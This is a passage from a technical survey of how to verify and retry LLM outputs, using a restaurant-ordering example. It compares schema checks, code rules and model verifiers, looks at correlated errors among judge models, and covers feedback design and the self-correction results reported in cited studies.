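In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) show why it is a bad idea to drop the schema check, even though a verifier that can read an order for its meaning can presumably also notice a missing field. They took 112 graphs in which people had mapped how the statements in a text support or attack each other, and made 404 faulty copies with one defect each. Then they had both ordinary code and Gemini 3.7 Flash check them.

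| Defect | Caught by the model in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|
| Missing field | 96% |
| Duplicate identifier | 100% |
| Reference to something that doesn't exist | 100% |
| Statements that support each other in a circle | 97% |

The code caught all the errors, as it was certain to, and accepted every correct graph. The model rejected 11 of the 112 correct graphs, so a system with retries would send about one correct graph in ten back for needless revision. On 6.2% of the correct graphs, the model's verdict changed between identical requests. The model took 2.8 seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the code.

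A verifier can also miss simple type errors that any schema check would catch. In *ToolLoop* (2026), Qwen-Max agreed with human judgements in 94 of 100 cases. The disagreements mainly concerned rules for single arguments. For instance, Qwen-Max sometimes accepted a fractional number where the schema required an integer.

A schema check only helps if the developer has put the rule in the schema. In a second test, Bąba and Chudziak had a model complete the 112 graphs. The model always followed the rules for fields with a fixed list of values. But the schema allowed any text in one field, where an informal instruction asked for a recognised type of argument, and the model invented types in 24 of the graphs. Bąba and Chudziak argue that neither code nor a verifier could have caught this, because neither had a list to compare with. That seems too pessimistic about the verifier, which had made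 many justified complaints about the same field in the earlier test. Adding a list of recognised types to the schema, though, would have prevented the error.

Code rules can also be wrong when they depend on outside data. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) used rules to check 9,930 commands for 482 command-line tools without running them. The rules caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All of these wrong rejections came from one rule, which looked up a command's options in the tool's help text and rejected real options that the text left out. The other rules, which checked the syntax and whether the program existed, caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one.

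### What each check catches

The next table lists the measured rates. They come from different models, tasks and prompts, so a higher rate in one row doesn't mean that the error is easier to find. "Rejects" means rejections of correct outputs.

| Error | Schema check | Code rule | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field or wrong type | 100% (Zhang and colleagues) | Unnecessary | 96% for missing fields, rejects 10% (Bąba and Chudziak) |
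| Duplicate identifiers, broken references or circular links | Mostly no | 100% (Bąba and Chudziak) | 97–100%, rejects 10% (Bąba and Chudziak) |
| Tool, command or option that doesn't exist | Only if the schema lists the permitted ones | 96% of invalid commands, rejects 10% (Althoubi) | 61–98% for tools, often with an error message to read (Huang and colleagues) |
| Valid argument that doesn't fit its description | No | Only with suitable data | 63–71%, rejects none (Zhang and colleagues) |
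| Existing tool that doesn't suit the task | No | Rarely | 4–37%, older models (Huang and colleagues) |
| Query that runs but answers another question | No | Rarely | 23–41% with one method, rejects 6–17%; 64% with three, rejects 33% (Alrashed and colleagues) |
| Valid calls that don't complete the task | No | Only if code can test the final state | 87.5%, rejects 3% (Zhang and colleagues) |

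## What do verifiers miss, and why?

The simplest verifier for the restaurant would be the model that wrote the order, called again with a different prompt, so the developer has no second model to pay for or test. But if the model took "only one with avocado" to mean both bowls when it wrote the order, it may misread it the same way when checking.

### When the verifier resembles the generator

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as verifiers on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and school maths to general knowledge. The models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as Llama 3), and those of models from other families.

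The study compares pairs of models by *verifier gain*, which is the precision of the check minus the generator's own accuracy:

gain = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) − *p*.

A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero. The made-up check from the first section, with a true accept rate of 90% and a false accept rate of 25%, has a gain of 13.5 points for a generator that gets 80% of orders right. For a generator that gets 40% right, the gain is 30.6 points, because there are more errors to remove. If a program resamples until the verifier accepts something, its accuracy rises by the same amount in the long run. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, and the gain predicted well which pairs would improve most.

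The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a different family. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate verifiers, but they were no better at improving their own answers. They also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their family, and slightly fewer from other families.

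Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards solutions that resemble the verifier's own. They compared different models' solutions using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one accepted from the other. They also suggest that some models do most of their checking while solving the problem, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

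The trend for strong models may have another cause. When a strong model checks its own answers, the errors are harder to notice because the generator is also strong, as described below. When it checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models. This affects the averages over all models less, since every model's answers appear in each comparison. A verifier from another family therefore seems better on average, but it is less clear how much of strong models' leniency towards themselves comes from the resemblance between verifier and generator.

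Gains from verification were also larger for logic puzzles and maths than for factual questions. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as supplying it. Checking most of a restaurant order is more like checking a Sudoku, because the verifier can compare the order with what the customer said. But whether the dressing contains peanuts is a factual question, and the verifier can only guess if that information isn't on the menu.

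### New evidence for the same model

A model can find more of its own mistakes if it can consult something other than its answer. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model make ten attempts at each of about 1,300 office tasks, such as writing reports and completing spreadsheets. The same model then had to pick the best attempt at each task. It had the source files and could run code, but it didn't have the right answers.

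VeriHarness splits this work between separate calls to the model. One call looks for points on which the attempts disagree and checks them against the files. A second tries to refute the points on which they agree, and a third weighs the findings. Suppose a task asks for a company's revenue, and two attempts give 100 million dollars while a third gives 120 million. The first call finds that the 100 million comes from a draft and that the final report has 120 million. The second finds that the revenue is in euros, though all three attempts gave it in dollars.

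The table gives the average scores over five benchmarks, with the same model as generator and verifier in each column.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads and scores the attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Same, with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Best attempt every time | 62.7 | 63.1 |

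Reading alone helped little. Access to the files added one to two points, and VeriHarness's division of labour and its written advice on what to check added about two more. Even the best version of self-checking achieved less than a third of the possible improvement.

Many of the remaining errors appeared in all ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues examined Opus's work on one benchmark, which covers banking, law and consulting. Where all ten attempts agreed, including cases where all ten left something out, they were wrong 34% of the time. Where they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

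The call that tries to refute shared claims never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it upheld many wrong ones. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. A verifier for the restaurant could make the same mistake by counting two bowls, as the customer wanted, without checking the avocado.

Zhang and colleagues also had the model study failed checks and write its own advice. In two runs on different benchmarks, it arrived at the same rule, that a recalculation doesn't confirm a result by matching what the attempts have in common.

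### Errors that many judges share

If one verifier is unreliable, a developer might ask several and go with the majority. This works well only if the verifiers make different mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published verdicts from eight judge models on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Of 11,015 wrong maths answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. At that rate, if the judges' mistakes were independent, six or more would accept a wrong answer only about 15% of the time.

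Iyengar then compared a single verdict with the majority vote of nine, each from a judge picked at random from the eight. The first two rows show how voting changed the two accept rates. The last row shows how it changed the share of problems solved when a program draws 64 answers and submits one of the accepted answers at random.

| Effect of nine verdicts instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
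| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 (50.7% to 53.4%) | × 0.75 |
| Right answers accepted | × 1.03 (93.1% to 95.5%) | × 1.07 |
| Problems solved | Almost no change | +4.8 points |

The improvement on GPQA was smaller with fewer answers to choose from, at 1.2 points for 4 answers and 3.3 for 16. On MATH-500 the eight extra verdicts made almost no difference, with changes between −0.3 and +0.1 points whatever the number of answers.

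### When voting lowers precision

Voting turns a verdict that most judges share into a near certainty. That helps with a wrong answer that fools a few judges and hurts with one that fools most of them. To see which effect wins, let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the true and false accept rates of a single verdict, and *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ those of a majority of *k* verdicts. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for precision by *pT* gives

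precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*T*)).

For a given generator, *p* is fixed, so precision depends only on the ratio *F*/*T*. Voting therefore lowers precision exactly when

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁,

that is, when it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. The pooled figures for MATH-500 meet this condition, but only just (1.05 against 1.03). Taken problem by problem, nine verdicts lowered precision on 61% of the maths problems, though the average stayed at about 72%. On GPQA they raised it for 86% of the questions.

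Iyengar gives an example that also works for restaurant orders. Suppose 40% of orders are right, and the judges always accept 90% of these and always reject the other 10%. Of the wrong orders, 60% are deceptive, and a judge accepts these 75% of the time. A judge accepts the other 40% only 5% of the time. With a single verdict, the false accept rate is 47% and precision is 56%. With a very large number of verdicts, the majority accepts every deceptive order and no other wrong orders. The false accept rate rises to 60%, the true accept rate stays at 90%, and precision falls to 50%.

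Voting can still be a good idea even if it increases false acceptances. Suppose the wrong orders are the same, but each verdict has a 60% chance of accepting any right order. With enough verdicts, the majority accepts every right order, so *T* rises from 60% to 100%. Precision rises from 46% to 53%, even though the restaurant accepts more wrong orders.

To tell which case applies, a developer needs a sample of outputs that people have marked as right or wrong, because the judges' agreement alone isn't enough.

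### Judges from different companies

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses and measured how often they made the same mistakes. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

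For *n* judges with an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one of them alone.

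Among the leading models, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they have the same developer or architecture, but also if they are more accurate. As models improve, using a judge from another company may therefore provide less independence than Lu and colleagues' results suggest.

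The errors of small open models were barely correlated with those of the leading models (0.07). Adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading judges from different companies did better without the open ones, so it isn't worth giving up much accuracy to get independence.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the ten open judges, which make so many errors that a few bad labels would have little effect. For judges that are right more than 90% of the time, a few bad labels could matter much more.

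*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) leaves the cause of the errors open for similar reasons. It compares language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the errors that Jev made with high confidence, even when prompted to watch for negation and for what a phrase applies to. All the judges may read too literally or share habits from training. The people who marked the answers may also have followed unstated conventions or disagreed with one another.

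For the restaurant, this means several judges could all misread "only one with avocado". If a request is truly ambiguous, adding judges can't settle it, and the program should ask the customer.

### Stronger generators, subtler errors

A verifier's false accept rate also depends on which model made the errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to maths, science and reasoning problems. As a verifier, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference.

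Weak generators often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice without solving the problem. Strong generators tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason from it consistently. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for superficial errors, and it found fewer in the work of stronger generators.

A verifier therefore helps least when the generator is already good. On one group of 181 maths problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma 2 27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to catch.

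Test suites, like verifier models, tend to miss a larger share of wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. Iyengar checked programs with the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really right. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna 7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by ability was almost the same as the ranking by this false accept rate.

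Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, seem to contradict this, since they found that weaker models produce more false positives. But they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Both can be true, as in this made-up example with 1,000 programs from each generator:

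| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs, all of which pass | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 40 | 30 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 5% | 30% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 17% | 3% |

The verifier accepts the strong generator's errors six times as often as the weak generator's, but a program that passes is still much more likely to be right if the strong generator wrote it. Having mistakes that are easy to catch is therefore not enough reason to keep a weak generator.

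Verifiers that give a score may accept more wrong answers from larger models mostly because the threshold is fixed. Iyengar looked at 19 models that score maths answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, about as many as chance would produce. The larger model's answers, both right and wrong, had scored higher overall, so more of them passed a fixed threshold.

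This comparison involved only two generators from the same family, so a new threshold may not always solve the problem. It is unclear how much of the drop from 68% to 17% a new threshold would have undone. Pass/fail tests of programs have no threshold to adjust. A developer who switches to a better generator should measure the verifier's accept rates again, because the old ones probably no longer hold.

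### Integers, cities and persuasive text

Verifiers miss some obvious errors. The verifier in *ToolLoop*, a system that creates training examples of tool use, accepted the fractional numbers in integer fields mentioned in the previous section, as well as a few calls that named another kind of place where the tool required a city. The fractional numbers did little harm, because *ToolLoop* also checks types with code. The wrong kind of place is harder to find with code, because the names of cities and other places are all strings.

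The verifier agreed with people 94% of the time, but this was measured on only 100 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 97%. The figure also combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones. If 90 of the 100 examples had been right, a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 90%. The paper treats the figure as a sanity check and warns that the verifier, which was the same model at every stage, could have consistent biases.

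Text within an output can also sway a verifier's judgement, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

### Right outputs that verifiers reject

Verifiers also reject correct outputs, and a verifier with a low false accept rate can still reject many of them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another, a model trained to score maths answers accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The two studies used different test data, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the second verifier would send back many correct answers.

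Difficult problems cause many of these rejections. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are judging, so their own mistakes can make a right answer look wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear relation to difficulty. A stronger verifier didn't help much on the hardest problems because it often couldn't solve them.

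Verifiers can also agree on a wrong rejection. In *HALLMARK* (2026), two models checked whether citations were genuine. They gave the same verdict on 894 of 1,119 citations, and 274 of these shared verdicts (31%) were wrong. In most of these errors, both models had flagged a genuine citation as false.

Code can also reject a right answer, for example one that has "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". When a model writes the checks, it may add requirements that aren't part of the task. *Veritas* (2026) compares model-written checks for command-line tasks with the benchmark's official ones. The model-written checks mostly erred by rejecting right solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong solutions. On another benchmark, giving the model more evidence and more rules about the subject made its checks worse, because the model added requirements that right solutions didn't meet.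 The extra information has to come with guidance on how to write checks.

A wrong rejection does the most harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied an agent that repaired software faults, with a verifier that withheld any repair it rated below 0.5. With a single attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of the faults without the verifier and 25.1% with it, because the verifier withheld some repairs that worked.

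## What should the model be told when it retries?

After a rejection, the restaurant's program can send the same request again (*resampling*) or add a description of the problem (*retry with feedback*). Resampling sometimes works because the software picks tokens partly at random, so the next order may be right. But according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a retry with the same prompt and evidence gives the model no information about the failure.

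### The loop

In code, a loop with feedback can be quite short:

```python
def take_order(request, menu, max_calls):
    previous, feedback = None, None
    for call in range(max_calls):
        order = generate(request, menu, previous, feedback)
        feedback = (schema_check(order)
                    or code_rules(order, menu)
                    or verifier(request, menu, order))
        if feedback is None:
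            return order
        previous = order
    return None
```

Here each check returns `None` if it finds nothing wrong, and a description of the problem otherwise. The loop works like this:

1. The generator writes an order. On the first call, it has only the customer's words and the menu.
2. The program runs the schema check, then the code rules, then the verifier, and stops at the first one that finds a problem.
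3. If no check objects, the order goes to the kitchen and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the program puts the rejected order and the feedback into a new request.
5. If the calls run out, the program withholds the order, and someone has to ask the customer.

Every new order goes through all the checks from the start, even if only the verifier rejected the previous one. The generator might introduce a new error while fixing the old one, such as writing a quantity in words or leaving out the peanut allergy when it moves the avocado to the right bowl.

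This version reports only one problem at a time, so an order with both guacamole and a wrong dish needs two retries. Code rules take almost no time to run, so it's better to run them all and report every error.

### What the new request can contain

Suppose the generator has split the two bowls correctly but written "guacamole" instead of "avocado". The new request could include any of the following:

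| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
| Original task | The customer's words, the menu and the instructions |
| Failed output | The order with guacamole |
| Location | `items[0].add[0]` |
| Observed value | `"guacamole"` |
| Allowed alternatives | `"avocado"`, `"tofu"`, `"sesame seeds"` |
| Explanation | The kitchen doesn't offer guacamole with this bowl |

A weak message would be "Invalid order. Please try again." A strong one might be:

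```
Problem: items[0].add[0] is "guacamole", which the kitchen
does not offer with this bowl.
Available additions: "avocado", "tofu", "sesame seeds".
Use one of these only if it is what the customer asked for.
Keep the rest of the order as it is.
```

The fourth line matters if the customer did ask for guacamole. A generator that just picks something from the list would produce an order that passes the menu lookup but is still wrong. The schema should also provide a way to ask for clarification, like the status field in Li's restaurant benchmark.

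If the order has avocado on both bowls, there is no list to offer, because avocado is a permitted addition. The feedback has to come from the verifier and explain the conflict:

```
Problem: items[0] has quantity 2 and "avocado" in "add",
so both bowls have avocado.
The customer's words: "only one with avocado".
Keep the allergies and the total number of bowls as they are.
```

### Fifty text adventures

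In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested which parts of the feedback help. They used TextWorld, software that generates simple text adventures, to create 50 games with three rooms, four objects and a goal two steps away. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, which the software ran from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model could try again, with at most four calls per game.

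In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. Ray and Goyal compared four kinds of feedback, always together with the rejected plan:

- **Raw message:** command 1 isn't possible in the current state. (The count starts at zero, so this is the second command.)
- **Location and value:** a JSON record with an error label, the position of the failed command and its text, "open chest".
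- **Full feedback in prose:** the position, the failed command, and up to 12 commands that are possible at that point.
- **Full feedback in JSON:** the same information as a record, plus an error label.

The table shows how many of the 50 games each model solved on the first call and in total.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, first call | Qwen, total | Llama 3.1 8B, first call | Llama, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
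| Raw message | 8 | 14 (28%) | 6 | 8 (16%) |
| Location and value | 11 | 18 (36%) | 8 | 9 (18%) |
| Full, in prose | 9 | 35 (70%) | 6 | 29 (58%) |
| Full, in JSON | 9 | 36 (72%) | 7 | 29 (58%) |

With the raw message, retries succeeded in only 6 of the 42 games that Qwen had failed at first, compared with 27 of 41 with the full JSON record. For Llama, retries succeeded in 2 of 44 games with the raw message and 22 of 43 with the full record.

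Nearly all of the gain came from the list of possible commands. The location and value alone made little difference here. They added almost no new information, since the raw message already included the command's number and the model could see its rejected plan. A location would probably help more with a message such as "Invalid order", which doesn't identify the field.

Prose worked about as well as JSON, though the JSON record needed somewhat fewer calls (130 instead of 147 for Qwen, and 149 instead of 161 for Llama). The results were also similar when the software chose tokens with some randomness. In 60 such runs with Qwen, the raw message led to 17 wins, prose to 41 and JSON to 44.

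More calls didn't make up for poor feedback. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen solved four and Llama solved two with the raw message, whether they had four, six or eight calls.

Feedback also can't help if the check misses the error. Ray and Goyal gave Qwen a set of 15 short programming tasks, each with one visible test. Its first answers all passed the visible tests, so the loop stopped without giving any feedback, but one of the programs failed the hidden tests.

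The study is small, and both models are weak by current standards. The list may also help more in a text adventure than elsewhere, because part of the difficulty is finding a phrase the game accepts. In the example above, the model first wrote "take spork", and its successful plan used the exact wording from the list, "take spork from type 4 chest".

### When the feedback contains the answer

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) found a similar pattern in a very different task, checking translations of English sentences into formal logic. Its software uses a hand-written grammar of English to work out what a sentence can mean. "Every student read a book", for instance, could refer to one book or to many. The software accepts a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of these readings.

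Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and allowed up to three attempts to repair each.

| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| "Try again" | 4.8% |
| Short diagnosis | 22.8% |
| Diagnosis and structural differences from acceptable readings | 22.2% |
| The same, plus the formulas of acceptable readings | 62.6% |
| The same, plus situations in which the two formulas disagree | 61.6% |

Here a diagnosis alone helped considerably. The jump to 62.6% is less impressive, because the feedback then contained formulas that would pass the check, and the model only had to copy one. More surprisingly, over a third of the repairs still failed. The figures also measure only whether the repaired formula passed the check, and a formula can pass by matching a possible reading of the sentence that the speaker didn't mean.

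When a model retries a restaurant order, feedback that lists the permitted additions is more practical than feedback that gives the complete, correct order. The list narrows the model's choices without settling what the customer wants. A restaurant that already had the correct order wouldn't need the model to generate it.

### Explanations from a trained critic

If there is no list to offer, the feedback can still explain the mistake. Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find and explain eight kinds of error in conversations where an assistant uses tools:

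- calling the wrong tool
- calling a tool before the user has given all the necessary information
- using wrong values for required arguments
- leaving out, adding or getting wrong optional arguments
- confirming an action without having called the tool
- hesitating to call a tool although all the information is there
- making up information instead of calling a tool
- misreporting what the tool returned

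To make the critic's training data, Hamad and colleagues started with correct conversations about tasks such as booking a bus. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet insert one error into each of 2,400 conversations and explain it, and left another 2,400 unchanged. On test conversations made the same way, the critic found about 90% of the errors (its recall), and about 80% of its objections were justified. They call the second figure precision, although it is calculated over rejected outputs, not accepted ones.

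They then used the critic on real mistakes by three assistants. A conversation counted as a success if the assistant made all the necessary tool calls and took no unnecessary action, such as an unwanted booking. At every turn, the assistant saw the correct conversation up to that point, so an early mistake could not affect later turns. If the critic objected, the assistant revised its response once, with no further check.

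| Correction | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Assistant reviews its own response | 16.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Critic names the type of error | 20.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| Critic also explains the error | 27.9% | 10.6% | 10.2% |

The explanation helped Claude more than the error type did. This makes sense for errors in arguments, where the type alone doesn't show which argument is wrong. If a user wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle and the assistant searches with an invented date, the explanation can identify the date as the missing information.

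The Llama results are too unstable to be useful. Each figure is the average of two runs, and the reported spread suggests that one of them solved nothing.

The comparison with self-review also isn't quite fair. The critic was trained on thousands of examples with the same tools, and it learned from them when an assistant in this dataset should ask a question and when it should act. The assistants had no such training, so some of the critic's advantage probably comes from knowing the dataset's conventions. Hamad and colleagues don't claim that the critic works with unfamiliar tools.

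### Without outside feedback

The weak results of self-review fit earlier work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again without outside information. GPT-4's score on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Scores rose only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers.

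They also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the feedback prompt contained more informative instructions than the original request. With a better first prompt, the initial score was 81.8%, higher than any earlier result with self-correction. Revising then lowered it to 75.1%. A restaurant should likewise put its list of additions in the first request if the list is short enough.

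Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They first asked five models to find the first mistake in worked solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. The best, GPT-4, was right only 53% of the time. In a second test, the researchers supplied the location of the mistake, and PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, replaced the faulty step with a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 22% when it restarted from a random step.

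Newer models are much better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the first test with models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 found the mistake in 64 to 92% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 17 to 62% for GPT-4. So the general claim that models can't find their own errors is out of date, at least for short, unambiguous tasks.

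Even a very small amount of outside information helps. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told only whether their first answer was right. This improved accuracy over unaided self-reflection by between 1.1 percentage points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 percentage points (GPT-4o).

### Models that resist correct feedback

Good feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will correct its answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and sometimes the full solution, and explained the mistake. Software hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

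With these explanations, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the problems from a maths competition, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

Still, every model stayed below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. Jiang and colleagues had another model sort the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hadn't solved after ten attempts. In 63 to 100% of these cases, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude had failed to follow it. The 100% figures are based on few problems, since the maths competition has only 30. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may follow feedback better.

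It is unclear why models resist feedback. Their resistance had little to do with how confident they were, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the problem took. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two options even after being told those were wrong.

To reduce this repetition, Jiang and colleagues generated 25 new answers, discarded those that the model had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better than making the output more random, but it didn't close the gap. The restaurant's program could likewise discard any new order that it has already rejected. This is safe when a menu lookup rejected the order, but if a verifier rejected the right order by mistake, the program would keep discarding it. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem because every rejected answer in their experiment was wrong.

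Writing the feedback from an answer key can also make a retry loop look better in tests than it will be in real use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing retries only with feedback that the finished product will have.

### When a revision does harm

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both for 29 open models that revised their answers without outside feedback. The *recovery rate*, *r*, is the share of wrong answers that the revision puts right. The *harm rate*, *h*, is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a share *p* of the first answers is right, accuracy changes by

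(1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*.

Revision therefore helps on average only if *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*). Two of Zhang's results show how much depends on *p*:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17% | 89% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Revision helps if *p* is below | 65% | 87% |
| Answers repaired | 381 | 122 |
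| Answers spoiled | 44 | 159 |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one spoiled its right answers more than three times as often and still gained, because it had so few to spoil. (A first score of 17% is very low for this model, so something in the setup probably held it back.)

Across all models and tasks, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases. Zhang tried five wordings of the request with 11 models on the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, while forceful instructions to change the answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

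In the restaurant's loop, *p* is lower because only rejected orders get a retry. The made-up check in the first section accepts 720 of 800 right orders and rejects 150 of 200 wrong ones. Of the 230 rejected orders, 80 are right, so *p* falls from 80% to 35%. If retrying repairs 60% of the wrong orders among these and spoils 10% of the right ones, the loop gains 90 right orders and loses 8.

Mistaken feedback is more dangerous than a plain request to reconsider, because it directs the generator towards a specific wrong change. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, self-correction by five models without a reasoning phase improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the model had changed it to fix a problem that didn't exist. Self-correction did the most harm on easy questions, where the first answer was most likely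 to be right.

Tests can mislead a generator in the same way. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a program that passed all the official tests for a task but failed tests that a model had helped to create. The failure message would have led the generator to change correct code. The paper's method for correcting programs avoids this by ignoring tests from unreliable sources. An older method, ConTested, often gave such misleading feedback, and its programs remained less accurate than the uncorrected ones.

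More detailed feedback may reduce the damage as well as increase the repairs. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models looked for faults in solutions and flagged 877 of them, although 505 of these had the right final answer. The generator then tried again with one of two kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers to the faulty steps | 39.2% | 5.3% |
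| Richer feedback | 48.7% | 3.6% |

With the richer feedback, accuracy on the flagged solutions rose from 57.6% to 76.2%. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt itself, since the experiment didn't include a retry without feedback.

ToolCritic's explanations also did some harm. Hamad and colleagues had people inspect Claude's responses in 100 conversations. Among the cases they counted, the critic's full feedback corrected 26.7% and improved another 26.7%, but spoiled a correct response in 6.7%. The percentages fit a total of 45 cases, so 6.7% is three responses. Self-review spoiled 5.4%, apparently two of 37. These counts are too small to tell the methods apart.

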